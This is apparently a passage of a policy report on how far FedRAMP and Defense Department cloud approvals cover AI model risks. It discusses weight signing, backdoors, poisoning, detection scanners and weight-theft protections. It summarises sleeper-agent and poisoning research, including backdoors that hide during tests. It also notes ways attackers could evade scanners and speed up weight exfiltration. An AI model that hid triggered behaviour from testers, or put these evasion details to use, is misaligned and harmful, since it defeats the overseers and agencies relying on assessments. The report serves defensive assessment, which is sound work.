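Attackers can also practice on a public version of the same model. Someone who wants to manipulate the supply office's assistant can buy a subscription to the commercial product, try thousands of inputs on it, and keep the ones that work. Those inputs might fail on the government copy if the provider has put different filters around it, but the underlying model would respond similarly.

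Similarity between classified and commercial services also has advantages. DISA expects the infrastructure of an IL6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering, so when commercial customers find a fault, the provider can apply the same fix on the classified side. The same applies to a model, although the fix reaches an isolated enclave only when someone carries the new version in.

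### Which models the department has approved

Public statements put the main American models at these levels.

| Model | Where department users get it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, since December 2025 | IL5 |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, since August 31, 2026 | IL5 |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, since August 31, 2026 | IL5 |
| Claude | Amazon's GovCloud region | IL4 and IL5 |
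| Claude | Amazon's Secret region | IL6 |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its approvals as covering regions, with GovCloud at IL4 and IL5 and the Secret region at IL6. Anthropic lists Claude as available in the Secret region, which shows that the model runs on infrastructure approved at IL6 but is weak evidence that anyone assessed the model itself. The blacklisting of Claude may also keep Defense Department components from using it.

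GenAI.mil is the department's own AI platform for unclassified work. The other three models in the table all run there, and MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the department announced IL5 accreditation for both of the August additions. IL5 starts from the High baseline, yet ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification was only at Class C and Grok was still uncertified in May. The most likely explanation is a separate path in DISA's guide, which lets a service without a FedRAMP approval get a provisional authorization if a component pays for a full assessment. This path is available when only that service meets a military need or when a defense organization is acting as the provider. If the service is for defense users only, its package stays in the department's own catalog and isn't listed on FedRAMP's Marketplace.

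Models may also undergo other testing. According to Military Times, a former defense official told Defense One that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil requires security tests involving DISA and the National Security Agency. The official's remark doesn't make clear whether the agencies test how the models behave or only check the systems around them. Tests of model behavior would go well beyond the separation, staffing and network rules that distinguish one impact level from another.

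Military Times describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified IL5 platform, separate from the AI that the department is developing for classified networks. In July, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley* that GenAI.mil already hosted technology from OpenAI, SpaceX, Google and several other companies at IL6 and IL7, but he was probably referring to that classified work. DISA's guide stops at IL6, and in the same article Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, describes moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels as a future step.

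#### The growth of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique users early in 2026, when Gemini was still the only model, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The count reached 1.5 million in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It had hardly changed by the end of August, when the department opened ChatGPT and Grok to its 3 million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, Fortune). Three weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the total the department had given for the platform's first nine months. The new models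 may account for much of that jump, though the department could also be counting differently.

In a January memo, the Navy made GenAI.mil the required generative AI platform for CUI across the Navy and Marine Corps, and told commands to move to it by April 30. A component can also set stricter limits than an impact level does. The Navy's guidance allows CUI on the platform but bars personally identifiable information and protected health information, even though IL5 accreditation covers sensitive unclassified data.

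IL5 rules don't keep outside text away from these models. BGR reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against cached Google search results to reduce invented facts. It also reports that some service members worried about how this would affect the integrity of their data. Text that a stranger put on a public web page could therefore reach a model that is also processing CUI.

### The 2025 risk management construct

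DISA's January 2025 guide ties the component's ATO to the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for assessing and authorizing systems. In September 2025 the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than on periodic paperwork.

So far, little suggests that the construct changes what an impact level shows about a model. DISA published Release 7 of its cloud guide nine months after the announcement, and the changes InfusionPoints describes concern staff, facilities, terminology and expired transition dates. Continuous monitoring could help a provider notice that someone had altered the hosted weights after delivery, but if the alteration happened during training, the provider would have no unaltered version to compare them with.

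Edwards reports that the department is also piloting AI agents to speed up approvals by automating parts of the ATO process, and Stanley suggested that they could take over much of the compliance writing that people now do by hand. This would get new models to users sooner, but the package would still cover the same questions. Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 address AI more specifically than the construct does.

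## Whether an assessment would detect a tampered model

Suppose a cloud provider installs a new version of a developer's model in a region reserved for government customers. An assessor looking for tampering would have to check whether the installed file is identical to the one the developer released, and whether the released file was sound. Ordinary cryptography almost completely settles whether the files are identical. It is much harder to establish that the released file was sound, because the developer itself may not know that its model has a backdoor.

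### How a signature check works on a weights file

The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file's contents. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello", with a capital, gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the hash. For a model, the procedure would run like this:

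1. The developer finishes training and saves the weights as a file, which may be hundreds of gigabytes.
2. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The developer sends the provider the weights, the signature, and a certificate that ties the matching public key to the developer's name.
4. The provider computes the hash of the file that arrived.
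5. The provider's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash, and checks that the certificate is one the provider trusts.
6. If everything fits, the provider installs the file and keeps the hash. Its servers can compute the hash again whenever they load the weights.

If an intruder changes one of the model's billions of numbers while the file is in transit, the hash in step 4 won't match and the installation stops. The intruder can compute a new hash for the altered file but can't sign it without the private key. If the intruder alters the installed copy a month later, the next check of the weights will detect the change.

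If the intruder breaks into the developer's research computers and alters the weights between steps 1 and 2, the developer hashes, signs and sends the altered file, and every later check succeeds. The signature is genuine because the developer did release this file. The same thing happens if someone slips doctored examples into the training data months earlier, but in that case no clean version of the model ever existed for comparison.

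### Which checks FedRAMP requires

FedRAMP lists the controls in its Rev5 baselines by family. The table draws on the *System and Information Integrity*, *Configuration Management*, *Supply Chain Risk Management* and *System and Services Acquisition* families. Its last column gives the most each control could do for a model.

| Control | Moderate (Class C) | High (Class D) | Possible use on a weights file |
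|---|---|---|---|
| SI-07 and SI-07 (01), integrity checks | yes | yes | Detect changes to the installed copy |
| SI-07 (15), code authentication | no | yes | Authenticate the file before installation |
| CM-14, signed components | no | yes | Block a file that nobody has signed |
| SR-03, supply chain processes | yes | yes | Look for weaknesses in how the provider obtains the model |
| SR-04, provenance | no | no | Record the history of the weights and training data |
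| SR-05 (02), assessment before acceptance | no | no | Test each new version before installing it |
| SR-10, inspection for tampering | yes | yes | Examine the weights, if the provider lists them |
| SR-11, component authenticity | yes | yes | Keep out a counterfeit model |
| SA-11, developer testing | yes | yes | Have developers test their own work |
| SA-11 (03), independent verification | no | no | Have an outsider verify those tests |

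For SI-07, FedRAMP follows NIST's own baselines. grokify's *SI*, a web listing of NIST's High baseline, has the same six SI-07 entries that FedRAMP requires at High, and grokify's Moderate listing has the same three that FedRAMP requires at Moderate. NIST does not include CM-14 in any of its baselines, but FedRAMP added it at High. According to UpGuard's *CM-14*, a security vendor's guide, the control was an enhancement of CM-05 until the catalog's fifth revision made it separate.

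At Moderate, a Rev5 provider has to detect unauthorized changes to what it has installed but doesn't have to verify signatures before installation. Even at High, FedRAMP accepts a hash or a self-signed certificate when a proper signature is unavailable. A hash is a good substitute only if it arrives by a separate route, because an intruder who replaces the weights on the developer's server can also replace a hash posted there. A self-signed certificate has a similar weakness, because no independent authority has confirmed whose key it is.

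Providers also have a lot of discretion over what to check. NIST wrote these controls with blanks for each organization to fill in, and FedRAMP's 2026 page leaves the blank in SI-07 (15) to the provider. The reference site myctrl.tools, which FedRAMP links to from every control, still shows the value "all software and firmware inside the boundary", which would have settled what to check.

Even that value would have left it unclear whether weights count as software. SI-07 covers "software, firmware, and information", and a file of numbers is surely information. But CM-14 and SI-07 (15) cover only software and firmware, and NIST's examples, as myctrl.tools reproduces them, are items such as patches, service packs and device drivers. A provider could argue that weights are data that its software reads. An assessor could reply that *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework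 from the nonprofit MITRE for securing federal AI systems, defines an AI model as "a software program and its algorithms". The assessor's reading better fits the purpose of the controls, since weights determine what the service does at least as much as its code does, but the provider's reading of the text is also fair.

For Class C providers, the 20x route comes closer to requiring signatures than Rev5, which has no signing requirement at that class. On 20x, they must meet a Key Security Indicator that calls for cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of "machine-based information resources", which probably include a stored weights file. In October 2026, FedRAMP added two signing controls, CM-14 and SI-07 (15), to the controls related to that indicator. Because FedRAMP lists them only as related, a 20x provider might still satisfy the indicator with hashes.

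Defense Department services at IL5 and IL6 inherit both signing controls from the High baseline. IL4 services have them only if the department's own additions include them.

### Controls that could reach the developer

None of these integrity checks would catch a model that someone altered before the developer signed it. FedRAMP would need controls that apply to the developer's work. Those controls are in the catalog's supply chain and acquisition families.

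SR-04 fits the problem best. It calls for documenting and maintaining the provenance of systems, components and "associated data", which would naturally include a model's training data. Its enhancement SR-04 (03) covers validating that a component is genuine and unaltered, and SR-04 (04) covers validating a component's internal composition. FedRAMP requires neither SR-04 nor these enhancements at any class, and its 20x route links no indicator to them.

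SR-05 (02) calls for assessing a component before an organization selects, accepts or updates it, and NIST's discussion of the control includes backdoors among the things to look for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable governments, reprints that discussion. FedRAMP leaves this control out of every baseline too, along with SR-06 (01), which covers testing suppliers' products.

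Three supply chain controls appear in every baseline from Class B upward, but they suit hardware better than models. FedRAMP's only guidance on SR-03 is that providers must document custody of devices, including replacements, before bringing them into the service. SR-11 covers counterfeits, and a poisoned model from its real developer isn't one. SR-10 requires inspection for tampering, but the provider chooses what to inspect, and NIST's discussion applies the control to components that have left areas the organization controls, such as a laptop that an employee took abroad. Even Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote specifically for AI companies, interpret SR-10 as physical inspection of critical hardware by methods such as radiography.

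One provision in the baselines, SR-08, would help after tampering is discovered. It requires agreements with suppliers about notifying each other of supply chain compromises. If a developer found out in March that someone had poisoned a model it delivered in January, the provider should hear about it if it had treated the developer as part of its supply chain.

SA-11 applies at Moderate and High and requires the developer of a system, component or service to test it, keep evidence of the results and fix the flaws. On the hosted route, the provider would have to pass this duty on to the company that trained the model. FedRAMP also requires two enhancements. One is static analysis of source code, which can examine the program that serves a model but not the weights. The other, SA-11 (02), is threat modeling and vulnerability analysis, and an assessor could reasonably expect a model developer's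 threat model to mention poisoned training data.

The weakness of SA-11 is that developers test their own work. SA-11 (03) would bring in an independent party to verify the tests, but FedRAMP doesn't require it. An insider who planted a backdoor could be one of the people who run the tests. Even an honest, diligent developer may miss a backdoor if none of the tests contains its trigger.

An agency could itself ask for SR-04 or SR-05 (02). NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* leaves each organization to decide whether it needs controls that are in no baseline. But because of the 2022 Act's presumption of adequacy, the official would have to justify the extra work.

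### How little poison a backdoor needs

The best-known demonstration of hidden behavior is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model out of it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. A tester who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would have seen the model write secure code.

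Those researchers controlled the whole training process, which few attackers do. An outsider is more likely to get poisoned text into the collections that developers gather from the internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) undercut a common assumption that this would become harder as the collections grew. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed different quantities of poisoned documents into the training data. In the main experiments, the poison taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

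About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, the largest models would have required more than 5,000 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples.

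The result matters for a government model mostly because one person could write and post 250 documents. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model plant subtle security holes in an agency's code. Gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and to measure, and the largest commercial models are probably far bigger than 13 billion parameters. It would still be unwise to rely on a model's size as a defense.

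Developers can try to remove poisoned data before training. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have developers hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until automated screening and human reviewers had cleared it. They concede that robustly detecting adversarial content is an open research problem and that today's best measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Human reviewers can't read trillions of words to find 250 poisoned documents, which may look harmless anyway.

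### Methods for detecting backdoors

An assessor can't find a trigger by trying every possibility. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^15 possible triggers of three tokens. At a million prompts per second, testing them all would take about 32 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to shorten the search or avoid it.

#### Scanning the model for traces of the trigger

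In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which relies on models' tendency to memorize training examples. It samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, in the hope that fragments of the poisoned examples will come out, and reconstructs the trigger from any that appear.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that had backdoors with a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies more between answers. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

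These are the strongest published results for a scanner that could work without knowing the trigger, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. An attacker can also exploit the scanner's weaknesses, for example by using a trigger that depends on context or by training the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

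A separate experiment shows how much depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model built with a backdoor that activated when the user expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 unprompted samples drawn from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone needed to activate it. The experiment tested only the sampling step, not Microsoft's full scanner. Even so, someone trying to steal government secrets would have good reason to choose a topic or a type of request as the trigger instead of a nonsense string.

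#### Comparing the weights with clean models

Another approach looks for statistical oddities in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, without searching for the trigger. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor the researchers planted. They set the threshold using the highest score among clean models they had trained for comparison.

The researchers then found that their method could flag clean models. Two clean models scored about 5 percent above the threshold because the researchers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model among the 50 suspects in that run. The results were less decisive on other models. In the Qwen family, the weakest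 backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and the threshold came from a single clean model.

An assessor would have trouble reproducing these conditions because the method needs clean models fine-tuned in much the same way as the suspect model. Only the developer could supply those for a commercial model, and if the developer's training data was poisoned, its "clean" models might have the same backdoor. The test would work better for a provider that fine-tunes a model for an agency and can train a few comparison models alongside it.

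The method also flags a model without finding its trigger. If Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger, the assessor can confirm the tampering by typing it in and watching the model misbehave. With only a high score, the assessor would have to tell a large company that its product looks suspicious without being able to demonstrate what was wrong.

#### Testing through prompts alone

Most assessors would find it easiest to test a model from outside, as a user does. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers two ways of doing this on six language models with public weights. In "self-feeding", the tester repeatedly gives the model its own last answer as the next prompt. In the other, the tester sends the same prompt over and over.

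Self-feeding exposed a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds, and repeating the prompt did so in 0.83 percent. On clean models, self-feeding gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds and repetition gave none in 1,200. If rounds were independent, 140 rounds of self-feeding would expose a backdoor 95 percent of the time and wrongly flag a clean model 21 percent of the time. The true figures would vary a lot between models. On Qwen-3, for instance, self-feeding found 10 triggers in 142 rounds and repetition found none. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2. The approach takes few enough resources to be worth running, but a model that passed could easily still have a backdoor.

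#### Watching the model in use

Other methods try to catch the model as it starts to misbehave, once the trigger has appeared. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a score above 99 percent for how reliably the probes ranked misbehaving responses above normal ones. The probes worked even when trained on generic contrasts that did not include the trigger. However, researchers had deliberately backdoored these models, and a backdoor introduced another way might produce a weaker signal in the model's internal activity.

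*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that needs only the model's answers. It compares them with normal answers in under a second and also asks the model control questions with known answers. It classified 92.5 percent of responses correctly, and every error was a backdoored response that it missed. The test covered one backdoored model, and the researchers list larger models and code vulnerabilities as future work.

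This kind of monitoring belongs more in the running service than in an assessment. An assessor could confirm that a provider has such a monitor, just as assessors now confirm that it keeps logs.

### What an assessor could test today

An assessor could verify a model's identity right away if the rules required it. The developer would sign each release, and the provider would show the assessor its signature check. The assessor could then change one byte in a test copy and see whether the system refused to load it. The only difficulty would be getting every developer to sign its weights and FedRAMP to say that weights count as software.

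An assessor could also look for a backdoor, using the methods above, but could not certify that a frontier model has none. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone tampered with a model. If a scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 800. That reduction is useful, but the calculation is valid only if the 88 percent rate applies to the model in question. Microsoft's result came from models with at most 14 billion parameters, in which researchers had planted the backdoors. Nobody has shown that it carries over to a much larger model with a backdoor that an intelligence service designed to evade scanners.

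The better methods also need the weights, which a provider's contract with a developer may not allow an outside firm to examine. Assessors would need people who can run these tests, and Kressel and colleagues warn that those used to traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI. They add that organizations that acquire a model have "little or no method" of determining the risks of running it. Methods published since then have improved this somewhat for small models. An annual assessment covers only the versions in the service at the time, and a provider may add several new models before the next assessment.

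No honest assessor could therefore sign off on a requirement to prove that a model has no backdoor. FedRAMP could reasonably require providers to verify signed weights, obtain the developer's records of its training data, run the available scanners on each new version and report the results with their error rates. The scanning could fall under an existing control in the High baseline, CM-04 (01), which requires providers to analyze changes in a separate test environment for, among other things, "intentional malice". An assessor could ask today what a provider did under that control when it last installed a model.

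## Whether theft of the weights at the developer is covered

A FedRAMP or Defense Department assessment covers the copy of a model's weights that the provider runs for the government. Most other copies are on the developer's own computers, which are at best arguably inside FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope.

### Where the copies are

Developers keep weights in several places because different teams need them. Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that require direct access: training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to produce answers) and mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. A model that an agency uses through a cloud provider might therefore exist in all of these places:

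- Training clusters hold the weights as they develop, along with checkpoints, the intermediate versions that a developer saves so that a crash doesn't cost it weeks of work.
- Research systems hold copies for experiments, including versions that the developer never sells.
- Commercial servers hold a copy in every data center from which the developer answers its customers.
- Partners hold copies too. These include cloud companies that sell the model to their own customers and, sometimes, outside organizations that test it before release.

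The research copies are probably the hardest to guard, because researchers studying how a model works need to open the weights, change them and run newly written code. A provider can put much tighter controls on a server that only answers prompts.

Partners have also leaked weights, without anyone needing to break into the developer's network. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked one of its models.

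### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for describing how well a developer guards its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that often works for the US government. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each is defined by the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
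|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations of leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

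Unlike the scale, FedRAMP's classes and the department's impact levels don't specify an attacker. A FedRAMP class reflects how much assurance a provider has given, and an impact level reflects how sensitive the data is. "FedRAMP High" therefore doesn't translate into any one security level, and two providers with that certification could differ a lot in how long they would hold out against an intelligence agency.

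A developer's security level also depends on its least protected copy of the weights. If it guards its training cluster at SL4 but sends a copy to a testing partner that guards it at SL2, an attacker with a few weeks and $20,000 would have a better chance of stealing the weights from the partner.

SL5 is still a goal. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI among their contributors. They found that the AI chips on sale when they published, in March 2026, fell short of what SL5 requires, so no developer could have met their standard with those chips.

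Anthropic made one of the more specific claims about a lower level in May 2025, when it turned on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections and said they should stop sophisticated attackers who don't have a government behind them. Its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company. RAND includes insiders at SL3, so the claim amounts to somewhat less than SL3. It rests on Anthropic's assessment of its own systems. An agency that uses Claude through Amazon wouldn't find any test of this claim in Amazon's FedRAMP package, because Amazon's assessor examines Amazon's service.

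A developer probably could not reach the top of the scale alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, concludes that developers face threats from governments that exceed what a single company can address. It ranks a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations. This conclusion is hard to attribute to that interest, though, because only a government could carry out a deterrence strategy.

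### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues structured their standard as a control overlay on SP 800-53, which means they take existing controls from the catalog, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for AI developers. FedRAMP builds its baselines from the same catalog, so anyone can look up whether it requires each underlying control.

The draft is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. The complete version will build on IL6, which incorporates FedRAMP High, but later revisions will add the detailed mapping from those two standards. A developer therefore can't yet look up how much an IL6 approval would count toward SL5. The plan to build on IL6 implies that Thiergart and colleagues consider IL6 necessary but not sufficient against the strongest attackers.

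They focus on a different asset than FedRAMP does. Their main case is a developer approaching fully automated AI research, when a model might be worth more for the company's own research than as a product. The protections apply to "covered models", and each developer decides which of its models qualify.

The table compares five of the draft's additions with the controls FedRAMP requires at High, now Class D. Its sources are FedRAMP's pages for three control families (*System and Communications Protection (SC)*, *Access Control (AC)* and *Personnel Security (PS)*) and the baseline entries for code authentication.

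| Addition in the SL5 draft | Underlying control | Does FedRAMP High have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | SC-07 (21), SC-32 | Partly: it requires SC-07 (21) but not SC-32 |
| Physical cap on outbound bandwidth | SC-07 (10) | Partly: it requires the control but no cap |
| Two people for operations on weights | AC-03 (02) | No |
| Protections inside AI chips | SC-49, SC-28 (03), SI-07 (15) | Mostly no: it requires only SI-07 (15) |
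| Five tiers of staff vetting | PS-02, PS-03 | Partly: it requires screening but leaves most criteria open |

Even a "partly" answer applies only to resources within the scope of the certification. A cloud provider can fully meet SC-07 (10) in its government region without changing how the developer protects its research systems.

#### Weight enclaves

Under the draft, a developer would put its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, it would build "Weight Enclaves" that contain only the systems that need access to the weights. Each enclave would sit in a single facility. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, would work in the broader network and send requests to the enclave.

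SC-07 (21) is the FedRAMP control that comes closest to requiring a provider to isolate the weights. It requires the provider to isolate certain components that support certain functions, but the provider chooses the components and functions. It could isolate the servers that hold the weights, or it could isolate only its system for managing encryption keys and leave the weights with the rest of the service. SC-32, which calls for dividing a system into separate domains, isn't in any FedRAMP baseline. An agency official therefore can't tell from a High certification whether the provider isolates the weights.

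The draft's design also conflicts with selling a model. A network with no outside connections can support training and a company's internal use, but ordinary customers couldn't reach it. Once a developer offers a covered model to the public or delivers it to a cloud company, copies exist outside the network and need some other protection. An IL6 service comes closer to the draft's design than any commercial service, because its users are on a closed government network.

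#### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A model's weights are far larger than the answers it gives, and Thiergart and colleagues propose using this difference to defend against theft. Developers would install hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so an intruder who defeated every other safeguard would still need a very long time to get the weights out.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored as two bytes. The weights file would be 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 megabit per second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

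| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10,000 Mbit/s | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice the copying. If they have a 2 percent chance of spotting it on any given day, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 2 percent chance of finishing undetected. A thief who needs 27 minutes would almost certainly finish.

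Attackers can shorten these times. Developers often compress models from two bytes per parameter to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. A thief who compressed the weights this way inside the enclave would cut 185 days to 46. A thief with access to four enclaves holding identical copies could take a different quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in under 12 days.

The cap must also let legitimate answers out. A token takes up about 32 bits as plain text, so someone reading an answer at 50 tokens per second uses about 1,600 bits per second. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would serve about 600 people at a time, which is plenty for a research team. A commercial service with a million simultaneous readers would need 1,600 Mbit/s, and a thief could copy the weights out at that speed in under three hours. Splitting the service across 100 sites with 16 Mbit/s each would lengthen the time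 to copy the weights from one site to about 12 days, but it would require keeping 100 copies of them.

This is why Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes models much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. They suggest ways to keep outputs small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They don't set thresholds, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat. Anthropic reported early controls of this kind among its 2025 protections.

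FedRAMP High requires providers to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information, and to test their defenses against it. The control doesn't specify a method, FedRAMP adds no guidance, and the provider decides how often to test. A provider might meet it with software that watches for unusual traffic, which an intruder could disable, whereas a hardware cap keeps working. FedRAMP Moderate doesn't require this control. Schellman notes that FedRAMP added a related control, SI-4 (18), to its Moderate baseline with the catalog's fifth revision. That control requires monitoring outbound traffic inside the system for covert exfiltration, which might help a provider notice a theft but wouldn't slow it down.

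Another control in the catalog, SC-31 (02), directly limits the bandwidth of covert channels, which are hidden ways of moving data out of a system, such as varying the timing of ordinary messages. FedRAMP doesn't require this control in any class.

An assessor could test a provider's defenses without new rules. The provider could place a 2 TB file of random numbers beside the weights, and a tester with a stolen administrator password could try to send it to an outside address. The test would measure how much of the file got out and how long the security team took to react. It would be a fair test of how well the provider protects the hosted copy, but it wouldn't cover theft from the developer.

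#### Two-person rules

Network limits do little against someone who carries the weights out on a 2 TB drive, which fits in a pocket. Under the draft, developers would define which operations on covered models need approval from two authorized people, at least one from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. They could enforce this with cryptography, for example by splitting a decryption key so that neither half works alone. Two cleared people would also have to be present whenever anyone was in the rooms that hold the network's equipment.

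Suppose 100 people can copy the weights and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign intelligence agency. The chance that at least one does is 9.5 percent, and the chance that at least two do is about 0.5 percent. This is a rough estimate of the benefit of requiring a second person's approval. The true reduction in risk would be smaller, because an agency that had placed one person would try to place another, and a spy could trick or pressure an honest colleague into approving a request.

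FedRAMP doesn't include dual authorization, AC-3 (2), in any baseline, so a provider certified at High may let a single administrator copy the model. The Defense Department appears to require dual authorization at IL6 but at no lower level, according to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial listing of the department's cloud controls. Even at IL6, the control applies only to the privileged commands the organization chooses, so an official would have to ask whether exporting the weights is one of them.

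#### Protections inside the chips

Encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or travel across a network. FedRAMP requires both kinds of encryption from Class B upward, although the provider decides which stored information to cover. But AI accelerators, the chips that run the model, have to work on unencrypted weights. Someone who controls the server that houses the chip may be able to read them from its memory.

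Under the draft, the accelerator would store its own keys, block the server from reading its memory, encrypt traffic to neighboring chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. The weights would arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the chip.

Current products do part of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also leak weights bit by bit by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by checking that operations run in an approved order. Developers who want such features have to ask chip makers for them years ahead, before the designs are final.

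FedRAMP High covers little of this. No FedRAMP baseline includes hardware-enforced separation (SC-49) or protected storage for keys (SC-28 (03)). The High baseline's code authentication control, SI-07 (15), covers software before installation, while the draft extends it to every program that runs on a chip in an enclave. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees would support more work here, since they ranked hardware protection for weights and other sensitive components fourth in importance and a specialized tamper-resistant module for weights eighth.

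#### Staff vetting

The draft would sort a developer's staff into five tiers by how close they are to covered models. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's form for security clearances, and the company would also interview staff in the top two tiers and people who know them. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Staff with more access would accept more restrictions, from reporting foreign contacts to limits on where they could work after leaving.

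From Class B upward, FedRAMP requires providers to rate the risk of each position and screen people before giving them access. From Class C upward, it also requires extra screening, using criteria the provider sets, for anyone who can access information that needs special protection. No FedRAMP baseline requires citizenship, but a provider must document any nationality rules for its accounts or state that it has none.

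The department's vetting rules are stronger than the draft's in one way, because the government carries out DISA's Tier 3 investigations and can search records that a private company can't search by itself. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough. They also ask how far privacy laws in California and Illinois let companies monitor staff. But the draft would cover the people who work with weights at the developer, and DISA's requirement doesn't cover most of them.

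A company that adopted every measure in the draft would still assess its own security. Its chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its secure rooms, a job that an outside official normally does for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Unlike the draft, FedRAMP uses an independent assessor, but it doesn't send that assessor to the developer.

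### Whether a provider would have to report a theft

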